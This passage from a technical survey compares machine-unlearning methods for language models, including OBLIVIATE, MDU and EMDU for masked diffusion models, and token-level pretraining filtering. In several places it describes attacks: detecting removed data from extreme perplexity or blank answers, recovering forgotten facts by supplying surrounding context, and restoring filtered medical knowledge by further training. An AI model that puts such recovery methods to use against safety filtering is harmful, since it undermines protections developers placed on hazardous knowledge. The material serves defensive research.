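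OBLIVIATE is more exposed to this objection. On TOFU, the perplexity of the forgotten text was 38.7 for the retrained reference and about 17 quadrillion for the treated model. Xu and colleagues count high perplexity as success, because one way to tell whether a text was in the training data is to look for unusually low perplexity. An attacker could just as easily look for extremely high perplexity. The TOFU test on which OBLIVIATE scored 0.94 did not detect this difference between the two models at all.

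The model's answers can also reveal that something was removed. Given a sentence about a book by one of the forgotten authors, the retrained reference model continued with a bland remark about practical guidance, while OBLIVIATE's model returned nothing. Xu and colleagues see blank answers as a sign of effective unlearning, with some loss of fluency. But if the model returns nothing for a private person's name and answers for other names, that is a sign that someone asked for her data to be removed.

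Near-synonyms can leak the fact in a different way. Suppose the model's second choice is Gangnam, a district of Seoul, instead of Busan. Blocking "Seoul" raises Gangnam's probability from 0.06 to 0.60, so the model gives a more precise version of the forgotten fact. Lowering Seoul's logit by 3 raises Gangnam's probability to 0.41. Trimming makes this worse because it removes unlikely words and keeps close alternatives. Flattening the leading candidates prevents any one of them from dominating, but with four candidates, Seoul and Gangnam would still hold half the probability between them. Blocking the synonym as well works better, but it brings back the problem of finding every alias.

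### Names, passages and subjects

For a name or a birthplace, the logit adjustment has the advantage that the developer can choose where the old answer ends up. If $p$ is its current probability and $r$ the probability that a retrained reference would give it, the right setting is

$$\gamma = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Lowering the probability of "Seoul" from 0.90 to 0.5 requires a $\gamma$ of about 2.2. The developer has to estimate $r$, perhaps by hiding the person's name, and needs a separate $\gamma$ for each word. UNDIAL uses one value for all words, so it will suppress some facts too little and others too much. For the digits of a phone number, flattening the leading candidates makes more sense, because a model that had never seen the number would assign the digits roughly equal probabilities. OBLIVIATE's poor results on small forget sets count against using it for a few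 individuals.

A developer removing a passage usually wants to stop the model from reciting it, and doesn't mind if one word ends up less likely than it should be. Blocking suits this aim, and PROD's largest gains over other methods were on long code. A milder target can also be enough, because recitation requires every word to be right. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.31, the chance of producing them all is less than $10^{-25}$. But a model that always picks its most likely word will still recite the passage perfectly if the original word remains the most likely at each position, so $\gamma$ must be large enough to make another word more likely. Neither target guarantees that the model will keep other passages. In the tests on songs and books, UNDIAL also suppressed most of the passages that the model was supposed to keep.

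No single passage contains everything a model should forget about a broad subject such as biosecurity, so blocking a vocabulary covers more of the subject than blocking the next token. The repair terms are essential here because the list will include words with harmless uses. It also matters less if the forgetting is noticeable, since the developer may announce that the model has forgotten the subject. The right answer to each question must still stay hidden. A model that always ranked that answer last would score zero on WMDP, so OBLIVIATE's scores of 26.9% and 24.3% at least rule that out. RMU is a strong competitor for this use. Its WMDP scores are slightly higher, but it does less damage to general knowledge and takes about an eighth of the training time.

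## Unlearning in models that write by filling in masked words

A developer has to change one prediction to stop a next-token model from writing "Seoul" after "Ji-Yeon Park was born in". A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, so it may write "Seoul" before her name, after it or in the same step. Removing the fact from this kind of model therefore means changing many predictions. The first published method for doing this dates from May 2026, and an improved version followed in October.

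### How LLaDA and Dream learn and write

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each text, they drew a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and blanked out each token with probability $t$. BERT always works on 15% of the tokens, whereas LLaDA sees some texts with hardly any blanks and others with almost nothing else. It predicts every blank from all the visible tokens, on both sides. With $M$ for the blanked positions and $\tilde{x}$ for the text with its blanks, the loss is

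$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Dividing by $t$ gives lightly and heavily masked texts the same weight on average. A six-word sentence has an average of three blanks when $t$ is 0.5 and 0.6 blanks when $t$ is 0.1, and dividing each number by its $t$ gives six. The loss is an upper bound on the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to whole texts, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on their average log-probability.

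To make a chat model, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA further on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses. They padded short responses with end-of-text markers and trained the model to predict these markers like any other token. LLaDA can therefore end an answer early by filling the remaining blanks with end-of-text markers, or leave the answer empty by filling every blank with them.

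When LLaDA answers a question, the user sets the number of blanks and the number of steps. At each step, the model predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and blanks out the rest again. With 128 blanks and 32 steps, it keeps about four tokens per step. Fewer steps save time, but the model predicts each token independently of the others chosen in the same step.

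*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead started from the weights of an existing next-token model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it to fill in blanks on 580 billion tokens, about a quarter of LLaDA's training data. A next-token model uses its activations at one position to predict the token at the next position. Dream keeps this shift so that the earlier training remains useful. Its loss gives more weight to blanks that have visible words nearby.

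*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a newer 8-billion-parameter model that on average outperforms both of the older models used in the main unlearning experiments.

### Why next-token losses don't carry over

A next-token model's probability for an answer is the product of one probability per word, and both gradient ascent and NPO use that product. In a six-word answer ending in "Seoul", such a model always predicts "Seoul" from the question and the five preceding words. In a masked diffusion model, each of those five words may be visible or blank, so the model might have to fill in "Seoul" in any of $2^5 = 32$ contexts. Training against the fact in one context may leave the model able to produce it in another. The probability of the whole answer also depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks, and it can't be calculated as a simple product.

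*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adapts six existing methods by replacing the answer's negative log-probability with LLaDA's fine-tuning loss on a randomly masked answer. This makes NPO usable, but the weight that shrinks as the model forgets an answer then depends on an estimate from a random mask instead of the answer's probability.

To measure unlearning, Lee and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would give the correct answer. They masked 128 random subsets of the answer, averaged the loss on the masked words and converted the average into a probability. Part of the answer is usually visible to the model in this test, so the estimates aren't comparable with answer probabilities from next-token models. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimeROME-DLM* that some methods for editing facts also rely on assumptions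 that fail when a model generates text over several steps.

### Hiding the question to find a target

Lee and colleagues' own method, *Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (MDU), gets its target distribution from the model itself. If the developer hides the question, the model has to guess from whatever part of the answer is visible. Fine-tuning on a fact moves the model's prediction with the question away from its prediction without it. MDU reverses this, so that the model responds to a question from the forget set as if it could not read the question. Each training step works as follows:

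1. Take a question $x$ and its answer from the forget set, and mask the answer at random to get $\tilde{y}$.
2. Have the current model predict the blanks from $x$ and $\tilde{y}$.
3. Have a frozen copy of the untreated model predict the same blanks from $\tilde{y}$ and a row of blanks $m$ in place of the question. This prediction is the *anchor*.
4. Update the current model to bring its prediction closer to the anchor.

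With $p_0$ for the frozen copy, the target at position $i$ and the loss are

$$a_i(w) = \frac{p_0(w \mid m, \tilde{y})^{\tau}}{\sum_u p_0(u \mid m, \tilde{y})^{\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{y}) \,\|\, a_i\big)\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the anchor's preference the target keeps. Suppose the partly masked answer is "___ ___ was born in ___", and for the last blank the frozen copy gives London a probability of 0.64, Paris and Tokyo 0.16 each, and Seoul 0.04. With $\tau = 1$, these probabilities are the target. With $\tau = 0.5$, the formula takes their square roots and rescales them to 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11. With $\tau = 0$, every word gets the same probability, and MDU becomes maximum-entropy training. If there is a retain set, MDU adds the ordinary fine-tuning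 loss on it.

A model that matched the anchor perfectly would still differ from the retrained reference, which can still guess a Korean city from Ji-Yeon Park's name. The anchor lacks that clue in this example.

Lee and colleagues hid a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, and had the anchor, a frozen copy of the model, finish partly written answers. It completed "The author's full name is" with Rizvi Alvi, born in Karachi, an answer in the right form but with the wrong name.

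### MDU on TOFU and RWKU

The authors in TOFU are invented, so Lee and colleagues first had to train the models on them, with 1,000 passes through the data for LLaDA and 300 for Dream. They then tried to make each model forget 10% of the authors. The table shows how much of the correct answers still appeared in the models' output, measured by ROUGE-L. All the methods in the table used a retain loss.

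| Method | LLaDA, forget set | LLaDA, retain set | Dream, forget set | Dream, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

MDU did better than the adapted methods at most settings. Lee and colleagues describe a smooth trade-off in which low values of $\tau$ forget more and high values preserve more. LLaDA's scores here don't fit that description, because raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 lowered both the retain score, from 0.87 to 0.51, and the forget score.

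The description fits the results on RWKU better, where the models had to forget ten famous people, one at a time and without a retain set. With $\tau = 0$, MDU lowered LLaDA's score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the person from 0.49 to 0.02 and its score on closely related people and things from 0.55 to 0.33. With $\tau = 1$, the two scores fell to 0.11 and 0.43. NPO lowered them to 0.09 and 0.25, so MDU preserved more knowledge of related people and things at both settings. No single setting was best on every measure for Dream.

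Scores like these don't distinguish between very different answers. Asked who starred in *Enter the Dragon*, LLaDA answered Bruce Willis after MDU with $\tau = 1$. The star was Bruce Lee, so a user would get a fluent but false statement with half of the right name. The NPO model answered the same question by repeating "persever". On TOFU, the correct birth date of the author Rajeev Majumdar is 9 June 1951. After MDU, the model answered 16 June with $\tau = 0.75$ and 26 October 1951 with $\tau = 1$, so part of the date survived each time.

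With $\tau = 0$, the replies to such questions were garbled or empty. The median perplexity of the forgotten answers rose from 2.6 to 25,452, compared with 15.8 for $\tau = 1$. Perplexity that high shows that knowledge has been removed, as it does with OBLIVIATE.

To see which words MDU changes, Lee and colleagues sorted the words of each answer into those repeated from the question, those that only give the answer its form, and those that state stored knowledge. They measured the KL divergence between the anchor and the model's prediction when given the question. MDU reduced this divergence by 20.6% for stored knowledge, from 2.67 to 2.12, and by 3.8% for repeated words, but increased it by 1.4% for words of form. MDU thus acts mainly on the words that state stored knowledge, but nearly four-fifths of their divergence remained, whereas a full match with the anchor would bring it to zero.

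### Answer words that inform the anchor

Ji-Yeon Park is one of the fictitious authors in TOFU. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) applied MDU to LLaDA and then asked the model where she was born. With $\tau = 1$, it answered in a complete sentence that she was born in Seoul. With $\tau = 0$, the sentence was garbled but still contained "Seoul, South Korea".

They trace part of the problem to the anchor. MDU hides the whole question but masks only a random part of the answer. The visible words have no loss of their own, but they affect the target for the masked ones. If the mask covers only "Seoul", for example, the frozen copy receives "Ji-Yeon Park was born in ___", whose ending it has memorised. The anchor then gives "Seoul" a high probability, and MDU trains the model to keep the fact.

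This happens often. In the six-word answer, one in six masks that hide "Seoul" leaves her full name visible. Because these masks tend to have few blanks and MDU averages the loss over the blanks, they supply a third of the total weight on "Seoul".

An example from Lee and colleagues shows the effect. They hid a question about the next project of Behrouz Rohani, another TOFU author, but the partly written answer still showed his name and the words "Thrawn saga". The frozen copy filled in that he was working on a novel continuing the saga, which is close to the correct answer.

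Garber and Tirer's remedy is to mask the entire answer in the text that the frozen copy reads, while the model being trained still sees the randomly masked version. The frozen copy now sees only blanks, so its prediction can depend on a word's position and the length of the text, but not on Ji-Yeon Park.

### A gradient that vanishes on memorised words

The other fault lies in the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. MDU minimises $D(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{anchor})$. The reverse, $D(\text{anchor} \,\|\, \text{model})$, has the same minimum but pushes the model towards it differently. With $q$ for the model's probabilities, $a$ for the anchor's and $z_k$ for the score of word $k$, the gradients are

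$$\frac{\partial D(q \,\|\, a)}{\partial z_k} = q_k\left[\log\frac{q_k}{a_k} - D(q \,\|\, a)\right], \qquad \frac{\partial D(a \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - a_k$$

Suppose the possible words are Seoul, Busan and Taipei, and the anchor gives each a probability of one third. The model has memorised the fact and gives Seoul 0.999 and the others 0.0005 each. In the left-hand formula, the logarithm for Seoul is ln(0.999 ÷ 0.333), or 1.098, and the whole divergence is 1.090. The two are nearly equal because the divergence is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, which are almost all on Seoul. The gradient on Seoul's score is about their difference, 0.008. The right-hand formula gives 0.999 − 0.333, or about 0.67, which is nearly 90 times as large.

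The gradients on Busan and Taipei are just as lopsided. MDU's version multiplies each gradient by the word's own probability, so it barely raises the scores of the alternatives. The table shows how the gradient on Seoul's score changes as the model becomes more confident.

| Probability of Seoul | D(model‖anchor), used by MDU | D(anchor‖model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
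| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.67 |

The anchor here is uniform, so the middle column is the gradient of plain entropy training, which has the same slow start. Garber and Tirer prove that, for any anchor that gives every word some probability, the gradient in MDU's version shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of the memorised word. If the model gives that word a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and the vocabulary has $V$ words, the total gradient is at most a constant times $\varepsilon \log(V/\varepsilon)$.

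With LLaDA's vocabulary of 126,464 tokens and a uniform anchor, MDU's version pushes harder than the reverse version until the memorised word's probability reaches about 0.93. The reverse version pushes six times as hard as MDU's at 0.99 and 54 times as hard at 0.999.

LLaDA was well inside that range after learning TOFU. Garber and Tirer examined 7,211 positions in the forget-set answers. The model gave the correct token a probability above 0.9 at 92.2% of them and above 0.99 at 77.2%. They then unlearned the answers twice with identical settings, changing only the direction of the divergence. The table shows the share of tokens whose probability was still above 0.9.

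| Passes through the forget set | D(model‖anchor) | D(anchor‖model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 11.2% |
| 9 | 35.5% | 8.5% |

The formulas predict the slow first pass in the middle column, but they don't explain why the gap never closed, since both losses have the same minimum. Both shares had stopped falling by about the seventh pass. Garber and Tirer suspect that training got stuck because the loss is not convex in the model's parameters. Their training schedule may be a simpler explanation for some of this, since it lowers the step size towards zero by the end of a run, which would make any method level off.

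The shares also include words like "was" and "in", which a treated model should still predict confidently. A model trained on a small dataset 1,000 times is an extreme case, and the fault should matter less for real facts that a model has learned less firmly.

### What each change contributes

Garber and Tirer's method, *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (EMDU), makes both changes:

$$L_{\text{EMDU}} = D(\text{fully masked anchor} \,\|\, \text{model}) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

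They tested every combination on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors, with $\tau = 1$ throughout. The scores are again ROUGE-L.

| Loss | Answer words visible to the anchor | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, retain | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| D(model‖anchor), as in MDU | some | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| D(anchor‖model) | some | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
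| D(model‖anchor) | none | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| D(anchor‖model), as in EMDU | none | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Either change alone produces nearly all of the forgetting. Combining them gives a much higher retain score, which the gradient analysis doesn't predict. The combination also protected knowledge outside the benchmark's invented authors. With a fully masked anchor and MDU's direction, Dream's score on questions about real authors fell from 0.65 to 0.15, but with EMDU it fell only to 0.61.

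EMDU is less selective without a retain set. On RWKU, it lowered LLaDA's fill-in-the-blank score for the ten people from 0.48 to 0.12, while the score for related people and things fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. But it also lowered Dream's score on plain questions about those related subjects from 0.36 to 0.15, whereas NPO lowered it only to 0.31.

### Two sets of figures for MDU

Garber and Tirer could not reproduce the published results of Lee and colleagues, who had released neither the models trained on TOFU nor the treated ones. Garber and Tirer therefore trained their own starting models from the published recipe. The starting scores of these models differ slightly from the originals', as the table shows.

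| Model and source | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, retain | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, Lee and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Untreated, Garber and Tirer | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| MDU, τ = 1, Lee and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |
| MDU, τ = 1, Garber and Tirer | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
| EMDU, Garber and Tirer | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

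The different starting models can hardly explain the gap in Dream's retain score, 0.903 against 0.394. Lee and colleagues did not publish the learning rate or the number of passes for the unlearning stage. By default, their released code takes its retain set from a file that TOFU reserves for evaluation. If they used that file for the published results, their retain scores would be too high. Garber and Tirer switched to the proper training file. It is also unclear how Lee and colleagues computed the score, because their paper describes a form of ROUGE-L that penalises both missing and extra words, while their code computes plain recall.

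The discrepancy affects how much EMDU improves on MDU. By Lee and colleagues' figures, MDU at its best settings retains more than EMDU, with retain scores of 0.868 on LLaDA and 0.931 on Dream, but forgets less. In the rerun, EMDU beats MDU on both retention and forgetting at every value of $\tau$ tested. Garber and Tirer were comparing MDU with their own method, but they tuned MDU over several learning rates and training lengths, and found that giving the retain loss more weight improved retention only at the expense of forgetting. They ran MDU once. Three runs of EMDU on LLaDA gave forget scores within about 0.005 of their average.

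Garber and Tirer also found a likely error in the RWKU results. Lee and colleagues report that the untreated LLaDA scores 0.395 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Garber and Tirer got 0.400 with the prompt format from the released code and 0.680 with RWKU's own format. In the released format, LLaDA tends to write "Answer: C", and the scoring program reads only the first letter, so it records the "A" of "Answer". If the published scores come from the same format, they are weak evidence of whether MDU preserves LLaDA's general knowledge.

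### Whether a retrained reference would stay silent

EMDU usually makes the model give an empty answer. LLaDA did so for 71.8% of the TOFU questions it was meant to forget, and Dream for 99.0%. On questions they were meant to answer, at most 0.5% of the replies were empty. On RWKU, between 35% and 60% of the replies about the forgotten people were empty.

The anchor is the likely cause. A frozen copy given only blanks has no subject to write about, and it may have learned during fine-tuning that a blank with no other explanation is often padding. But EMDU does more than teach the model to output end markers. When Garber and Tirer trained LLaDA directly to answer the forget-set questions with end markers, the model's forget score was 0.14 and its retain score was only 0.51.

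They consider an empty answer the safest outcome, since it can't leak part of a fact or state a false one, as with Bruce Willis. A developer can show the user "I don't know" instead.

A reference model retrained without the forgotten authors, however, would probably still answer questions about them. Having learned to answer questions about 180 other invented authors, it would most likely guess in the same style. The next-token reference model in the PERMU tests scored about 40% on a similar TOFU task, far above EMDU's 3% and 0%. Neither team reports results for a masked diffusion model trained without the forgotten authors, so there is no direct comparison.

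As with OBLIVIATE's blank answers, not answering also reveals whose data the developer removed. Displaying "I don't know" instead doesn't solve this unless the model gives the same reply for people it never learned about.

A model that gives empty answers could also still have the knowledge. When Garber and Tirer reworded the questions, the forget score rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 on LLaDA and from 0.000 to 0.008 on Dream. They also found only more end markers after the first one. The estimated probability of the correct answers was low too, at 0.008 for LLaDA and 0.001 for Dream. That estimate includes cases where most of the answer is visible and only the fact is missing, so it is better evidence of forgetting than the empty answers are. But it is an average over many words and could hide a few facts that survived. A stricter test would prevent the model from producing the end marker and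 check whether "Seoul" is still the most probable city.

### Context, answer length and denoising steps

MDU and EMDU train on randomly masked answers, but in use a model fills in partial answers it has generated itself, which depend partly on the settings for answer length and number of steps. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning* (ICML 2026) reports that unlearning results are highly sensitive to these settings. A model that seems to have forgotten a fact at one answer length may produce it at another.

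Garber and Tirer therefore repeated their TOFU tests with six combinations of token and step counts, from 32 tokens in 32 steps to 128 tokens in 128 steps. EMDU's forget score stayed between 0.025 and 0.037 on LLaDA and at zero on Dream. MDU's ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 on LLaDA and from 0.21 to 0.27 on Dream. The settings had a larger effect on the knowledge MDU was supposed to preserve. With 128 tokens, cutting the steps from 128 to 32 lowered the MDU-treated Dream model's score on real authors from 0.41 to 0.08, while the untreated model's fell only from 0.65 to 0.58. A developer who tests only one combination could miss serious damage.

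The ICML paper also finds that informative text on either side of a gap brings forgotten content back. An attacker might supply "Ji-Yeon Park was born in ___, the South Korean capital" and have the model complete it. (Outsiders can use the same approach to extract memorised passages from a model that nobody has treated.)

The proposed defence trains two models against each other. A separate language model, the context generator, writes passages to draw out the forgotten knowledge, and the diffusion model learns not to reveal it. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model for what it produces instead of giving it a target for each word. Because a reward for a finished answer doesn't show which of the many filling-in steps caused a leak, the method includes components to address this, as well as components to keep the training stable. According to the paper,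 the defence also works on contexts absent from training and preserves the diffusion model's general usefulness.

Training against an active opponent addresses a weakness that EMDU's tests don't rule out. Garber and Tirer varied the answer length, the number of steps and the wording of the question, but not the text around the gap. An EMDU-treated model that returns nothing when asked where Ji-Yeon Park was born might still fill in "Seoul" when given the rest of the sentence.

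## Masking unwanted text during pretraining

All the methods so far start with a model that has already learned the fact. A developer who controls pretraining, the long first stage of training on web pages, books and other text, can try to keep the model from learning the fact. Loss masking is much more powerful at this stage.

Skipping the loss at "Seoul" can help only before a model has learned where Ji-Yeon Park was born. If the developer sets $m_t = 0$ at "Seoul" wherever a pretraining text states her birthplace, no training step directly teaches the model to write "Seoul" there. The model can only predict her birthplace from other text, much like the retrained reference.

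The two models aren't identical, because "Seoul" still serves as context. The model can attend to the word when it predicts the next sentence, and training adjusts the activations there to help predict the words that follow. The model can therefore learn what tends to come after "Seoul" without learning when to write it.

### Three ways to treat one paragraph

Suppose a developer wants a model with no medical knowledge, and the training text includes this paragraph: "Doctors traced the malaria to mosquitoes, so the town drained its ponds. The work cost $40,000." A classifier marks "malaria to mosquitoes" as medical.

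| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing about medicine or the town |
| Mask the loss | The whole paragraph | Everything except "malaria to mosquitoes" | Towns with malaria and mosquitoes may drain their ponds |
| Hide the tokens | The paragraph with three blanks | Everything except the blanks | Doctors traced something, and the town drained its ponds |

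Loss masking keeps the paragraph coherent, but the model can still pick up a little medicine from the link between malaria and ponds. Hiding the tokens breaks that link by putting a special symbol in place of each one and also masking the loss there. With $\tilde{x}$ for the text with its blanks, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hidden}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

The drawback is that the model has to learn the harmless words from damaged sentences.

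### Finding the medical words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared all three treatments. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages.

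To label individual tokens, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They applied one to Gemma 2 9B, an existing language model, and used Claude models to describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly to it. Its neighbours also counted if even one of the features responded to them at all, so that the label would cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

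Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a classifier that needs less compute on 8.2 million tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on both sides of a token help show its meaning, for example whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model related to BERT. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier marks, and a perfect score is 1.

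The labels show that filtering out whole documents is imprecise. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but a separate document classifier marked only 18% as medical, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Dropping the marked documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical words in the rest.

Rathi and Radford tested this with models of 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token filtering and document filtering made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology text.

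### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

At 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the medical tokens made training more than 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. Dropping documents made it about 30 times less efficient. To calculate these figures, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. With $C_f$ for the computing spent on the filtered model, $L_f$ for its medical loss and $C_b(L)$ for the computing that ordinary training needs to reach loss $L$, the slowdown is

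$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b(L_f)}$$

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute would predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. This doesn't imply that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to teach the filtered model medicine.

The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute and the exponent is chosen for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a medical loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher.

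The 7,000-fold figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. Training compute in these runs grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is well outside that range, so the estimate depends on how the curve for unfiltered models is extended below the smallest size. The trend is more certain than the exact figure, since the slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering.

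Loss masking acts directly on the loss on medical text, so comparing methods by that loss favours it. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on non-medical subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores. On open questions about health, token filtering reduced correctness tenfold according to the paper's text, or up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. A filtered model may not indicate that it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its false answers could harm someone who relies on them.

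### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford also trained each model further on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model pretrained with documents dropped needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The model pretrained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one pretrained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many. Rathi and Radford's claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning therefore applies only to hiding tokens.

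In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a smaller advantage with their own models. The table shows how many tokens an attacker needed, relative to document filtering in the same study. The first column of figures follows from the ratios above.

| Treatment | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop documents | 1 | 1 |
| RMU after pretraining | 0.7 | 1.5 |
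| Mask the loss | 2 | not tested |
| Hide tokens | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Drop documents and add gradient ascent | not tested | 20.4 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained without the medical documents, which probably explains RMU's better result. The gap for hiding tokens is harder to explain. Model size may explain part of it, because the advantage of hiding tokens was larger at 1.03 billion parameters than in their smaller models. The two teams also used different training algorithms and filtered different shares of the text.

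In absolute terms, all these defences were weak. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 PubMed tokens to undo document filtering and 230,000 to undo token hiding, compared with roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data made models with 6.9 billion parameters substantially resistant to 300 million tokens of further training. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured recovery differently. A model can lower its loss on PubMed papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which is easier than learning to answer questions about dangerous biology.

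The strongest treatment in the table uses gradient ascent, which often ruins a model when applied after training. Glarou and Jaggi took one ascent step on the most medical of the dropped documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. At 1.03 billion parameters, this barely changed the loss on general text. They suggest that ordinary training continues to reinforce useful predictions while the ascent steps work against medical ones. At 113 million parameters, gradient ascent gave a better balance than six other losses, including maximum entropy. Restricting the ascent to medical tokens did less damage to biology knowledge but made the medical knowledge slightly easier to restore.

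### Errors in the labels

The best token classifier disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models using the altered labels. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. Even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective, though the effect levelled off at high error rates.

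A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it misses fewer medical tokens but marks more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn most of what they needed from the remaining text, but every increase in filtering somewhat reduced their general ability. The classifier was only slightly less effective when it was trained on labels for whole sentences or documents instead of individual tokens.

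As with span selection, a term that the classifier misses in every document probably does more harm than random errors. If the classifier doesn't recognise a drug's street name, the model consistently learns about the drug from text that uses that name.

### Understanding words without writing them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use loss masking for nearly the opposite purpose. They want a model to recognise toxic language without producing it, or to discuss a copyrighted work without copying it. Their method is called *selective loss to understand but not generate* (SLUNG). It keeps the risky tokens visible and trains the model normally on all the others. With $r_t = 1$ for a risky token and 0 for any other, the loss is

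$$L_{\text{SLUNG}} = -\sum_t \Big[(1-r_t)\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + r_t\,f(x_t)\Big]$$

In the masked version, $f$ is zero, so this is ordinary loss masking. The other version uses an *unlikelihood loss*, $f(x_t) = \log(1 - p(x_t \mid x_{<t}))$, which penalises the model for giving a risky token a high probability. The gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $p$, so it shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01 as the token's probability does. This makes training much less likely to diverge than with gradient ascent.

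For the toxicity test, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, a model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training data, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. They replaced about 5% of this text with Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. The masked version skipped the loss on every sentence that might be toxic. The unlikelihood version penalised only the clearly toxic sentences, because penalising borderline ones slightly harmed the model.

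They measured understanding by training a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's activations, and production by scoring the toxicity of the model's replies to 2,000 prompts. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxicity better and produced less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same posts. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences got no better at recognising toxicity, so the toxic text itself seems to have helped.

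Neither version harmed general language ability, as perplexity was about 10.8 for both and for ordinary training. But on harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.9 with unlikelihood loss, 17.1 with loss masking and 17.4 with ordinary training. Penalizing the model for predicting toxic posts evidently also made it slightly worse at predicting harmless ones in a similar style.

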